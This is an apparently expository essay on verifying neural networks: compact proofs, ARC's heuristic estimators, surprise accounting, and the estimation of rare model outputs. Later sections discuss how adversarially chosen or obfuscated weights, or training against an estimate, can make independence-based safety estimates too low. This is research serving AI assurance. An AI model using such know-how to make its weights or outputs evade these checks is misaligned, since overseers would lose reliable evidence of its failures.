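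For max-of-k, peeling has already removed what the rows of EQKE_err had in common. Gross and colleagues report that the average of the 64 rows has a length of 0.025, less than a seventh of the roughly 0.19 we would expect if the rows were independent (calculated from the norm of 12).

The correlations that remain can be tested without running the network at all. Split the four leftover factors into two halves, $A=A_1A_2$ and $B=A_3A_4$. Each of the 4,096 entries of EQKE_err is then a sum of 32 terms $A_{rk}B_{kj}$, so the weights themselves supply the sample, and

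$$V=\frac{\|AB\|_F^2}{\sum_k\|A_{\cdot k}\|^2\,\|B_{k\cdot}\|^2},$$

where $A_{\cdot k}$ is the $k$-th column of $A$ and $B_{k\cdot}$ the $k$-th row of $B$. Once the prover has $A$ and $B$, the denominator takes about 4,100 multiplications. The numerator takes on the order of $vd^2$ operations, as the Frobenius norm of the product did before.

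## Telling loose inequalities, missed structure and noise apart

A worst-case bound can be far above the true error for three reasons. The prover may have used a loose inequality when a tighter one was available for about the same computation. The network may contain structure that makes its errors cancel, and the prover hasn't found it. Or the errors may cancel the way random numbers do, with no explanation shorter than adding them up. Better mathematics can tighten a loose inequality, and more interpretability work can find missed structure, but neither will remove a gap that comes from noise.

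### Finding the source of a gap

The prover can test whether an inequality is loose by trying others that take about as much computation. In max-of-k, mean+diff doubled the certified accuracy with almost no extra computation. Further peeling lowered one error bound from 7.94 to 5.67, though the two bounds are for slightly different leftovers.

Another inequality suggests that more of the gap is looseness. Write $a_r$ for the row of $A_1$ that belongs to last token $r$, and $c_i$ for the column of $A_4$ that belongs to token $i$. Any difference within a row of EQKE_err then satisfies

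$$a_r\,A_2A_3\,(c_i-c_j)\;\le\;\|a_r\|\;\sigma_1(A_2)\,\sigma_1(A_3)\;\|c_i-c_j\|.$$

The distance $\|c_i-c_j\|$ is at most twice the length of the longest column. Computing the lengths takes on the order of $vd$ operations, and computing the two singular values takes on the order of $d^3$, regardless of vocabulary size. The published norms would give a bound of about 6 if every token's leftover vector had the average length, and about 25 if the longest vectors were twice the average length. Gross and colleagues needed on the order of $vd^2$ operations to reach 7.94, and they took that amount of computation as a measure of what they didn't understand about how the factors combine. Part of it may only reflect the choice of inequality, but checking this would require computing the token lengths.

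Next, the prover looks for structure in the leftover, using singular patterns, row averages and the correlation tests already described. Overlooking one relation can change an estimate by many orders of magnitude. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the rules for rows, columns and 3 × 3 boxes as 27 independent conditions, which gives 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are already valid raises the estimate to 15,218, but the true number is about $7\times10^{21}$.

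Most of that error comes from counting redundant conditions. Three boxes side by side contain every digit exactly three times, so if two of the three rows that cross them each contain every digit once, the third must too. The same is true of columns, so 6 of the 18 row and column conditions are redundant. Leaving them out raises the estimate by 15 orders of magnitude, to about $3\times10^{19}$ (our calculation), which is still more than 200 times too low.

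The last step is to replace the leftover with random matrices of the same shapes and norms, then recompute the true error and the bound. For EQKE_err, a rough version needs only the published norms and the assumption that the entries are independent and normally distributed. The product of the four matrices' typical entry sizes is 0.00092. The recursive bound multiplies this by about 25.5 for each of the two middle matrices, 34 for the largest row of $A_1$ and 4.7 for the spread of a row of $A_4$. The result is about 95, compared with 97.06 for the trained network.

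| | Trained leftovers | Random matrices with the same norms (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| True row difference | 1.85 | about 1.25 |
| Max row-diff bound | 7.94 | about 5 |
| Gap: max row-diff bound divided by true value | 4 | about 4 |
| Recursive max row-diff bound | 97.06 | about 95 |
| Gap: recursive bound divided by true value | 52 | about 75 |

If training had made these errors cancel, the gap would be wider for the trained errors than for random ones. It is about the same for one bound and narrower for the other, because the trained errors cancel slightly less than random errors would. So the gap gives no reason to search EQKE_err for a hidden mechanism that cancels errors.

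In modular addition, by contrast, the prover had missed structure. The gap is 14 at the frequency studied most closely, whereas random phases would give about 3. He, Wang and colleagues have since described, in similar networks, a balance among the phases that cancels the neurons' errors.

This comparison fits a principle that the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, adds that the reason may be a heuristic argument and that some such coincidences may have no proof. The principle doesn't imply a reason when a hundred errors add up to about ten times the size of one error, because that isn't an outrageous coincidence, but it would if they added up to a hundredth of the size of one error.

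The procedure can't prove that a leftover has no structure, because a short computer program can generate numbers that pass every practical test of randomness. Even when the gap matches that of random matrices, the prover doesn't know whether a better inequality exists, because failing to find one isn't the same kind of evidence as a measurement.

### Cancellation with no short explanation

Gross and colleagues suspect that when noise fails to compound, there is often no reason that a person could state briefly. In support, they cite error-correction results by Hänni and colleagues (2024) on randomly initialised networks. Training hasn't yet put any structure into such networks, so if errors stay small in one, the explanation is statistical, in that they stay small for nearly all weights the initialisation could have produced.

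That explanation is short, but it describes a distribution, while a compact proof is about one particular set of weights. The prover has to inspect those weights to show that they aren't among the rare exceptions, which may take as much computation as calculating the error directly.

Random weights can be incompressible and still have properties with short proofs, because a proof about the weights doesn't have to reproduce them. A counting argument shows that nearly all random weights are incompressible. There are fewer than $2^{n-20}$ descriptions shorter than $n-20$ bits, so fewer than one in a million tables of $n$ random bits has a description that short. But the prover can still bound the Frobenius norm of a random matrix with one pass through its entries. The claim that no short proof exists therefore has to be about a particular property, such as how several matrices combine.

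Gross gave Filan an example of such a property. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for a particular collection means computing the dot product of every pair. Gross says that a faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless someone chooses the vectors systematically.

A standard construction shows how much it helps to choose vectors systematically. It uses the 29,791 polynomials of degree at most 2 whose coefficients are whole numbers from 0 to 30, with all arithmetic modulo 31. Each polynomial $f$ has a vector with $31^2=961$ entries, one for each pair $(x,y)$. The entry is $1/\sqrt{31}$ if $y=f(x)$ and zero otherwise, so every vector has length 1. Two different polynomials in this set agree for at most two values of $x$, so the dot product of their vectors is at most $2/31$, or about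 0.065.

That argument covers all 444 million pairs without computing any of their dot products. The same number of random vectors in 961 dimensions would have a typical dot product of about 0.03 and a largest of about 0.19, but checking every pair would take over 400 billion multiplications.

Gross thinks compact proofs will need something like derandomisation, which means replacing a random choice with a systematic one that has the same useful property. Fine-tuning can suppress noise that does nothing anywhere in the network, but other noise comes from circuits that do important work elsewhere, and removing it would damage them. He hopes to deal with this second kind by rearranging the network so that what now works on average works systematically.

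Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about large networks if developers are willing to change the networks in this way. For models as currently deployed, he expects nothing much better than running every input and merging nearly identical ones. ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Both views imply that more interpretability work on an unmodified network won't be enough. They differ mainly on whether to change the network or the standard of evidence.

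### How hard it is to certify a random matrix

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. The method works if the signal is *sparse*, meaning that most of its entries are zero, and if the measurement matrix roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. An $M\times N$ matrix $A$ has the restricted isometry property (RIP) with parameters $s$ and $\delta$ if

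$$(1-\delta)\|x\|^2\le\|Ax\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|x\|^2$$

for every $x$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. In other words, any $s$ columns are nearly perpendicular and have length close to 1.

A random matrix with suitably scaled normal entries has this property with high probability for $s$ up to about $\delta^2M/\log N$. One way to certify it is to compute the dot product of every pair of columns. If the columns have length 1 and no dot product exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value, the squared length of $Ax$ differs from that of $x$ by at most a fraction $(s-1)\mu$. For random columns, $\mu$ is about $\sqrt{\log N/M}$, so this certificate works only for $s$ up to about $\delta\sqrt{M/\log N}$.

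Suppose $M$ is 10,000, $\log N$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.4. Ignoring constant factors, the property holds up to $s=160$, but the pairwise check certifies it only up to about 13. The certified limit is lower because it is calculated as if the errors from all the small dot products combined in the worst way.

In *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (2020), Ding, Kunisky and colleagues give evidence that no fast method does much better. They consider certifiers that never approve a matrix lacking the property and that approve most random matrices. They estimate that between the two limits such a certifier needs time of about $N^{s^2/M}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. An existing algorithm runs in about this time, so if the estimate is right, it is essentially tight.

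Ding and colleagues hide a defect in a random matrix by choosing a sparse direction at random and shrinking the matrix's effect on it, so that the matrix no longer has the property. A valid certifier must reject nearly all these matrices while accepting most ordinary random ones, so it would detect the defect. They prove that low-degree polynomials in the matrix entries can't detect it, and rely on a conjecture that, for natural problems of this kind, such polynomials do as well as any algorithm with a comparable running time.

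The conjecture is informal, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, which remains an open problem. Without the conjecture, the result rules out only methods based on low-degree polynomials. Wang, Berthet and Plan's earlier *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) assumes instead that finding dense subgraphs is hard, and covers only values of $\delta$ that shrink towards zero. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) covers every constant $\delta$, assuming that a problem about small sets in graphs is hard. It finds that certifying a weak form of the property is hard even for matrices that have a strong form.

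If these assumptions hold, a prover can understand exactly why a random matrix almost certainly has the property and still be unable to certify it quickly. So a wide gap isn't by itself evidence that the prover lacks understanding.

The results apply only partly to compact proofs. RIP concerns every sparse vector, and there are far too many choices of $s$ columns to try them all. But the row difference of EQKE_err involves 4,096 entries that anyone can compute. The comparison is closer for networks with non-linear layers, where the prover must cover an enormous number of inputs.

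Ding and colleagues study algorithms that receive only the matrix, whereas a compact proof can also include helpful data. Only the time needed to check the proof counts, so that data could have taken years to find. A property could therefore be hard to certify from the matrix alone and still have a short proof that nobody knows how to find.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate that assumes independence isn't a proof, so ARC needs another way to judge the explanation behind it. *Surprise accounting* adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. The first counts how many choices had to work out for no apparent reason. Both are measured in bits. An event with probability $p$ has $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit.

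ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all $2^8=256$ combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. Without an explanation, each output has a probability of one half, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
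| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last gate could have been an AND or an OR, so noticing that it is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which leaves $256\log_2(4/3)$ bits. Two halves of the circuit feed this gate, and comparing their NOT gates takes 15 more bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves slightly anticorrelated, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78. Noticing that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other takes another 7 bits. One half is therefore the negation of the other, so their OR is always TRUE.

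The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although the complete explanation depends on it. Someone who kept only the discoveries that clearly lowered the total might have discarded it. The totals also depend on what counts as a random circuit. If AND gates had been much more common than OR gates, finding an OR at the end would have added more than 1 bit.

In the earlier example of 100 errors of size 0.01, a total below 0.3 is so likely with independent signs that observing one leaves only about 0.03 bits of surprise, so it needs no explanation. If all 100 errors had the same sign, the surprise would be 99 bits, and a short explanation of why they agree would be very useful. In modular addition, random phases would give errors as small as the real ones about once in 10,000 tries, which leaves about 13 bits of surprise to explain.

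A proof has no equivalent of the 0.03 bits, because it must rule out even the least likely alignment. ARC gives an example from an image-recognition network, in which researchers explained a curve-detecting neuron by its connections from an earlier curve-detecting neuron. A formal guarantee would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers usually assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one, and surprise accounting allows that assumption.

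Using the method on trained networks has proved harder. Wu proposed that an explanation's total surprise should not exceed the number of bits of search that produced the network, which roughly equals its number of parameters. For Wu's max-of-k transformer, this limit is about 8,500 bits (calculated from its dimensions), or less if the network's behaviour doesn't depend on the exact weights. Wu didn't do this accounting, but strongly suspected that the estimator exceeded the limit. So a very accurate estimate may still be a poor explanation by ARC's standard.

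ARC's later work on small models has judged estimates mainly by how well they perform. In Wu's thesis, methods that use a language model's internal activations estimated the probability of rare outputs far better than ordinary sampling, but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce those outputs. For a small recurrent network on an algorithmic task, optimising such an estimate often gave higher accuracy than standard training. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) presents a "matching sampling principle" as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

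### Using a failed proof to find interacting features

A proof too loose to certify anything can still show where an explanation is incomplete. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck while compressing the modular-addition proof, he found he hadn't understood something he thought he had. The crosscoder project tries to turn this experience into a measurement.

To turn a crosscoder's description of a model into a proof, the prover computes the model's loss as if the crosscoder were exact, then bounds the difference from the real model's loss. If features never interacted, the prover could run each one through the network separately and add up the results. The amount of computation would then depend on the number of features, and the prover wouldn't have to run the whole network on every piece of text.

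Features interact, mostly where several of them feed the same neuron. The simplest bound treats every active feature as if it were the strongest, so with 100 active features, each would have 99 error terms as large as itself. Gross plans to identify the strongest feature at each neuron and measure how much every other feature contributes relative to it. The work required grows with the square of the number of features. If three features matter together at some neuron, the prover can analyse triples there, which makes the proof longer.

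Gross expected the full proof to be vacuous. He thinks the error bounds grow across layers because of the difference between the worst case and the random case, and that this difference is much the same for every network. So he proposed setting that difference aside and ranking the interactions between features by how much error each would add to the proof. This separates the looseness of the propagation from the interactions, where there may be something to learn.

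The project was four weeks old when Gross spoke to Filan. In the resulting paper, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the added training penalty raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%. At 30%, the other features total more than twice the strongest one, so in the worst case they could reverse the sign of the neuron's input and switch a ReLU on or off. At 80%, they total a quarter of the strongest feature, so they can't reverse the sign. These calculations use the paper's averages, so individual neurons will differ.

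Noise can still look like structure in the ranking, because the ranking adds the other features' contributions as if they all had the same sign. Suppose 99 features each contribute 1% as much as the strongest one. Their worst-case total is 99% of the strongest feature's contribution, but if their signs are unrelated, the typical total is about 10%. The random-sign test would show whether the features at a neuron act together.

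## Deciding when an independence-based estimate is enough

A worst-case bound holds for any weights, including weights chosen to deceive, whereas an independence-based estimate can be too low for such weights. For EQKE_err, the estimate uses only the norms of the four leftover factors, and an adversary can change how the factors line up without changing those norms. If the adversary rotates the leftovers of the query and key matrices until the strongest directions of all adjacent factors align, the largest singular value of the product rises from 7.6 to about 30. The product's Frobenius norm is at least that large, but the estimate is still 10.7. The bounds of 43 and 2,732, which also use only the separate norms, remain valid.

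An estimate can also fail without an adversary. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a report is $10^{-18}$. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas observing a report would take around $10^{18}$. But if the three conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the probability of a report is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher, even though the separate probabilities are the same.

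### The argument over proof

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would require developers to prove that a system meets a written specification, given a mathematical model of the world it acts in. The case for requiring a proof is strongest when someone may have chosen the weights or inputs to cause a failure, because an adversary looks for the coincidences that an independence assumption rules out.

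Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that if a model's weights hid an algorithm this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. A compact proof would probably fare no better, but its vacuous bound would make the failure visible, whereas an estimator would return an ordinary-looking number.

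ARC proposes watching the training process and recording each structure as it forms. That could work for a developer who trains the model, but not for someone who receives finished weights from a stranger. Requiring a proof also has limits, because a theorem covers only what its specification covers. A proof of accuracy on random four-token sequences gives no assurance about the sequences an attacker would pick, unless it certifies those sequences individually.

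Estimates are useful because worst-case errors compound. The attempted proof for a 33-million-parameter language model was informative within one MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Anyone who accepts only proof has no figure for such a model, even when a reasonable estimate is available. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from arithmetic. Let $N$ be a billion, and count the primes between $e^N$ and $e^N+1000N$. About one integer in a billion is prime there, so the count should be near 1,000. We can be quite confident that it is between 500 and 2,000, but proving even that range may require a computation too long for anyone to finish.

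The best reply is that the integers, unlike a model's weights, were not optimised. ARC makes a similar distinction when discussing real-world data. It is willing to learn about a model's inputs from samples, but not about the model itself, because training has optimised the weights to look good and perhaps to mislead. The same reasoning counts against assuming that the errors in those weights are independent. When that assumption fails, the estimate may understate the error, as it did for the largest entries of EQKE_err.

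### Starting from independence and correcting it

Heuristic estimators are an attempt to let arguments revise independence-based estimates. Christiano and colleagues define one as an efficient program that takes a formally stated quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess of the quantity. Like a proof checker, it doesn't look for arguments itself, so its output is only as good as the arguments people supply. It starts from the presumption of independence, and each argument corrects the estimate for a particular relation.

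They illustrate the starting point with a small logic circuit, and ask how often it outputs 1 when its three input bits are random. The following wiring reproduces the values they give:

$$x=z_1\ \mathrm{XOR}\ z_3,\qquad p=z_1\ \mathrm{OR}\ z_2,\qquad q=z_2\ \mathrm{OR}\ z_3,$$

$$\text{output}=(p\ \mathrm{AND}\ x)\ \mathrm{XOR}\ (q\ \mathrm{AND}\ x).$$

An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, $x$ is 1 with probability 1/2, and $p$ and $q$ are each 1 with probability 3/4. Each AND gate is then 1 with probability 3/8, and the output is 1 with probability $2\times\tfrac38\times\tfrac58=30/64$, or about 0.47. The true probability is 2/8, or 0.25, because only the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce a 1.

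The error arises because the two AND gates share an input, $x$. With an argument that includes this fact, we can treat the two values of $x$ separately. If $x$ is 0, the output is 0. If $x$ is 1, the output is $p$ XOR $q$, which is 1 with probability $2\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac14=3/8$ if $p$ and $q$ are independent. The estimate falls to $\tfrac12\times\tfrac38$, or about 0.19, which is now too low. We can then add the argument that exactly one of $z_1$ and $z_3$ is 1 when $x$ is 1. One of $p$ and $q$ is then certainly 1 and the other equals $z_2$, so the output is 1 only when $z_2$ is 0. The estimate becomes $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=1/4$, which is exact.

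Turning this into a general procedure has proved difficult. Christiano, Neyman and Xu built an estimator that accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. They ask for an estimator that satisfies six conditions:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of $aX+bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$.
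- Given a suitable version of a proof that $X\ge0$, the estimate of $X$ is never negative, whatever other arguments are present.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates $X$ to $Y$, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their separate estimates.

The fourth and sixth conditions are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "relates" precisely. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six.

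The midpoint between two worst-case bounds is a poor best guess because it can violate the second condition. Let $A$ and $B$ be bits about which nobody can prove anything. The provable bounds on $AB$ are 0 and 1, so the midpoint is 1/2. The same holds for $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. The four midpoints add up to 2, but the four products must add up to 1, since exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0. If we presume that the bits are unbiased and independent, we estimate each product as 1/4, and the estimates add up to 1.

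### Cherry-picked arguments

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave out one attractive condition, that a further valid argument should never make the estimate worse. If 50 of the 100 errors of size 0.01 are positive and 50 are negative, the estimator, given no arguments, correctly puts the total at 0. If someone then proves the signs of only the 50 positive errors, one at a time, the estimate rises to 0.5, even though every argument is valid.

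Proofs don't have this weakness, because adding a true lemma can't invalidate a bound. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that, once given a good argument, stays near the right value even if an opponent adds misleading arguments. They believe any fully precise estimator now available would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

In the 2024 paper, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues try another way of separating good estimators from bad ones, by requiring that an estimator can't predict its own errors. Write $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ for the estimate of $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$. For any smaller set $\Pi'$ contained in $\Pi$, they want

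$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\,\big|\,\Pi'\big)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi').$$

For example, let $Y$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. Given no arguments, the estimator assigns each digit an expected value of 4.5, so its estimate of $Y$ is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78. Before the estimator reads any proofs, the expected value of its later estimates should be 90. If that expected value were lower, the current estimate should already be lower.

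A stronger version requires the error to be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates. Both versions have drawbacks. An estimator could satisfy the equation by treating expressions about itself as a special case, and checking the condition means reasoning about a complicated program's estimates of its own output. So the paper also considers an external test, *accuracy*, which requires the errors to average zero over a known distribution of problems, or to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. Accuracy is easier to state but can be hard to achieve. For the expected product of jointly normal variables, the paper shows that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true.

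The rotation formula for EQKE_err fails the external test. Its estimates are about a fifth too low on average across the 151 networks, so someone who knew this could correct the next estimate without knowing why the estimates are low.

### Estimating rare outputs

Small transformers allow a direct test of estimators, because researchers with enough computation can measure the rare events being predicted. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Python tokens, and ran each model on $2^{32}$ samples from each distribution. They picked tokens that were the model's top prediction on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimator could use about $2^{16}=65{,}536$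 runs of the model to estimate those probabilities, too few for plain sampling to find most of the events even once.

Their independence-based method is quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). It records the vector from which the model computes its logits, for each of the 65,536 inputs. It then splits every vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing the rest. Presuming that the parts are independent, it pairs every first part with every second part. This yields 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the fraction of them that would produce the target token. (Sorting the first parts avoids going through the pairs one by one.)

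The benefit of QLD depends on how much each part contributes. If the event has probability $p$ and depends on only one part, QLD still needs about $1/p$ runs, like plain sampling. If both parts contribute equally and are independent normal variables, about $1/\sqrt p$ runs are enough, or 10,000 runs for an event with a probability of one in 100 million.

The main competing methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that favour the target token, test the model on those, and reweight the results to correct for the search. One version changes the probability of each input token separately, and another takes a random walk through whole inputs.

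| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

These are average losses, and lower is better. The loss formula gives 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. QLD has a lower loss than the constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling, but a higher loss than both kinds of importance sampling at every model size. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss fell and then levelled off, still above that of importance sampling. They attribute this limit to "a poor independence assumption".

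Before scoring, they also adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed this step and found that QLD's raw estimates are systematically too high, especially for the rarest tokens. QLD makes its two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other because a model's internal vectors have heavy tails and a few extreme coordinates. The error has the opposite sign to the one for EQKE_err because its direction depends on which relation the presumption of independence ignores.

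Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It samples vectors from a fitted distribution and keeps those on which the target token comes closest to being the model's top-scoring token. It then varies the vectors it kept, raises the threshold and repeats, and finally multiplies together the fractions kept at each stage. When estimates that are too high and too low are penalized roughly equally, it does better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and equally well on the two-layer one. When underestimates are penalized heavily, QLD does better because it tends to overestimate. The new method still relies on an independence assumption, because its fitted distribution treats the coordinates as independent, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst underestimates to that distribution's tails.

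Importance sampling can also fail, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD. If the search finds no input that produces the event, the estimate is zero, and this often happens for the rarest tokens. For example, if a model computed the cryptographic hash SHA-256, finding an input with a given hash would be infeasible, but treating the output bits as random would immediately give a good estimate of each hash's probability.

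### Competing with sampling at equal cost

Since 2025 ARC has judged its estimators against sampling with the same amount of computation. Averaging a network's output over $N$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $1/N$ times the variance of that output. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, about as long as its weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same time. The estimator may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1. ARC's estimator raises its estimate from 0 to only $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, until someone supplies a reason why the untested inputs should behave like the tested ones.

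An explanation that only stated the answer could satisfy an early version of the principle, so ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method describes each layer's activations by *cumulants*, statistics that include means, covariances and relations among three or more neurons. It calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, ignoring those above a chosen order. At width 256, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they do worse than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants.

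The researchers also prove that, for polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small target errors, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof guided the method's design. Two different neurons typically have a small covariance, which shrinks as the network widens, but a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink. The method can safely drop thousands of weak relations only because it handles these repeated terms separately. When the researchers removed that special treatment, the error stopped falling with width.

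The rare-event test was to estimate how often an output neuron's value exceeds 3 in a network with four hidden layers. Sampling was limited to 5,695 runs, so it could hardly detect probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The cumulant method's relative error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and the method beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

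These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current implementation, minor operations take up most of the running time, so the actual speed advantage may be smaller. When the researchers used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, training was slightly less efficient than with ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the guarantees apply to random weights and training makes the weights less random.

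Trained networks are the main open problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured component plus a random one, much as Gross and colleagues split EQKE into an explained part and a residue. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. In these networks, the high-order cumulants that the random-network method drops may be the largest. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and passing it to an estimator.

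ARC also doesn't require its estimator to check the explanation. It expects a second algorithm to build the explanation alongside training, and it wants the estimates to be accurate on average over the randomness of training. Anyone using an ARC-style estimator therefore has to trust the source of the explanation, whereas a compact proof can use data from an untrusted source because the proof check catches any false claim.

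### Choosing by purpose

Random sampling is hard to beat for estimating average accuracy on a known distribution of inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing 10,000 random inputs estimates any network's accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a network that fails on 0.08% of inputs, as the max-of-four networks do, the typical error is only about 0.03 percentage points. The cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 0.953 for the same networks. Like the proof, the sampling guarantee holds for any weights, including weights chosen to mislead the tester, provided that the tester draws the inputs independently after the weights are fixed. The proof's looser bound is therefore justified here only if a small probability of error is unacceptable, or if the tester wants to test the explanation as well as the network.

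Sampling takes too many inputs to show that failures are very rare. If 10,000 inputs produce no failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a billion takes 3 billion inputs without a failure. An estimate derived from the weights can cover rarer failures, because it can combine the probabilities of events that never occurred together in the sample. It can also be differentiable, in which case a developer can train the model to lower it.

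Neither use rules out a failure. Training a model to lower an estimate also favours weights on which the estimate is too low, so the estimator has to remain accurate under the optimisation it guides. And if an attacker picks the input, a single failing input is enough, however improbable it was under the original distribution. Ruling out failures takes a proof or an exhaustive check, though the proof doesn't have to cover every input. In the max-of-four case with largest token 40 and last token 10, a valid gap of 4 would guarantee the right answer on 4,107 specific sequences. A cautious operator could use the network only on certified inputs and send the rest elsewhere. Where no proof is available, Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing an estimator based on the consequences of its errors. For an audit of catastrophic failures, one that errs on the high side may reasonably be preferred.

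When a researcher is grading an explanation, an inaccurate estimate can be more useful than an accurate one, because the error can reveal structure that the explanation missed, such as the slight alignment among the leftover factors of EQKE_err. This works only if the researcher can measure the true value, at least by sampling. Surprise accounting also counts the length of the explanation against it. A worst-case bound is safer when the people proposing explanations have a stake in the result, because they can't raise a certified accuracy by leaving out a correlation that hurts their case.
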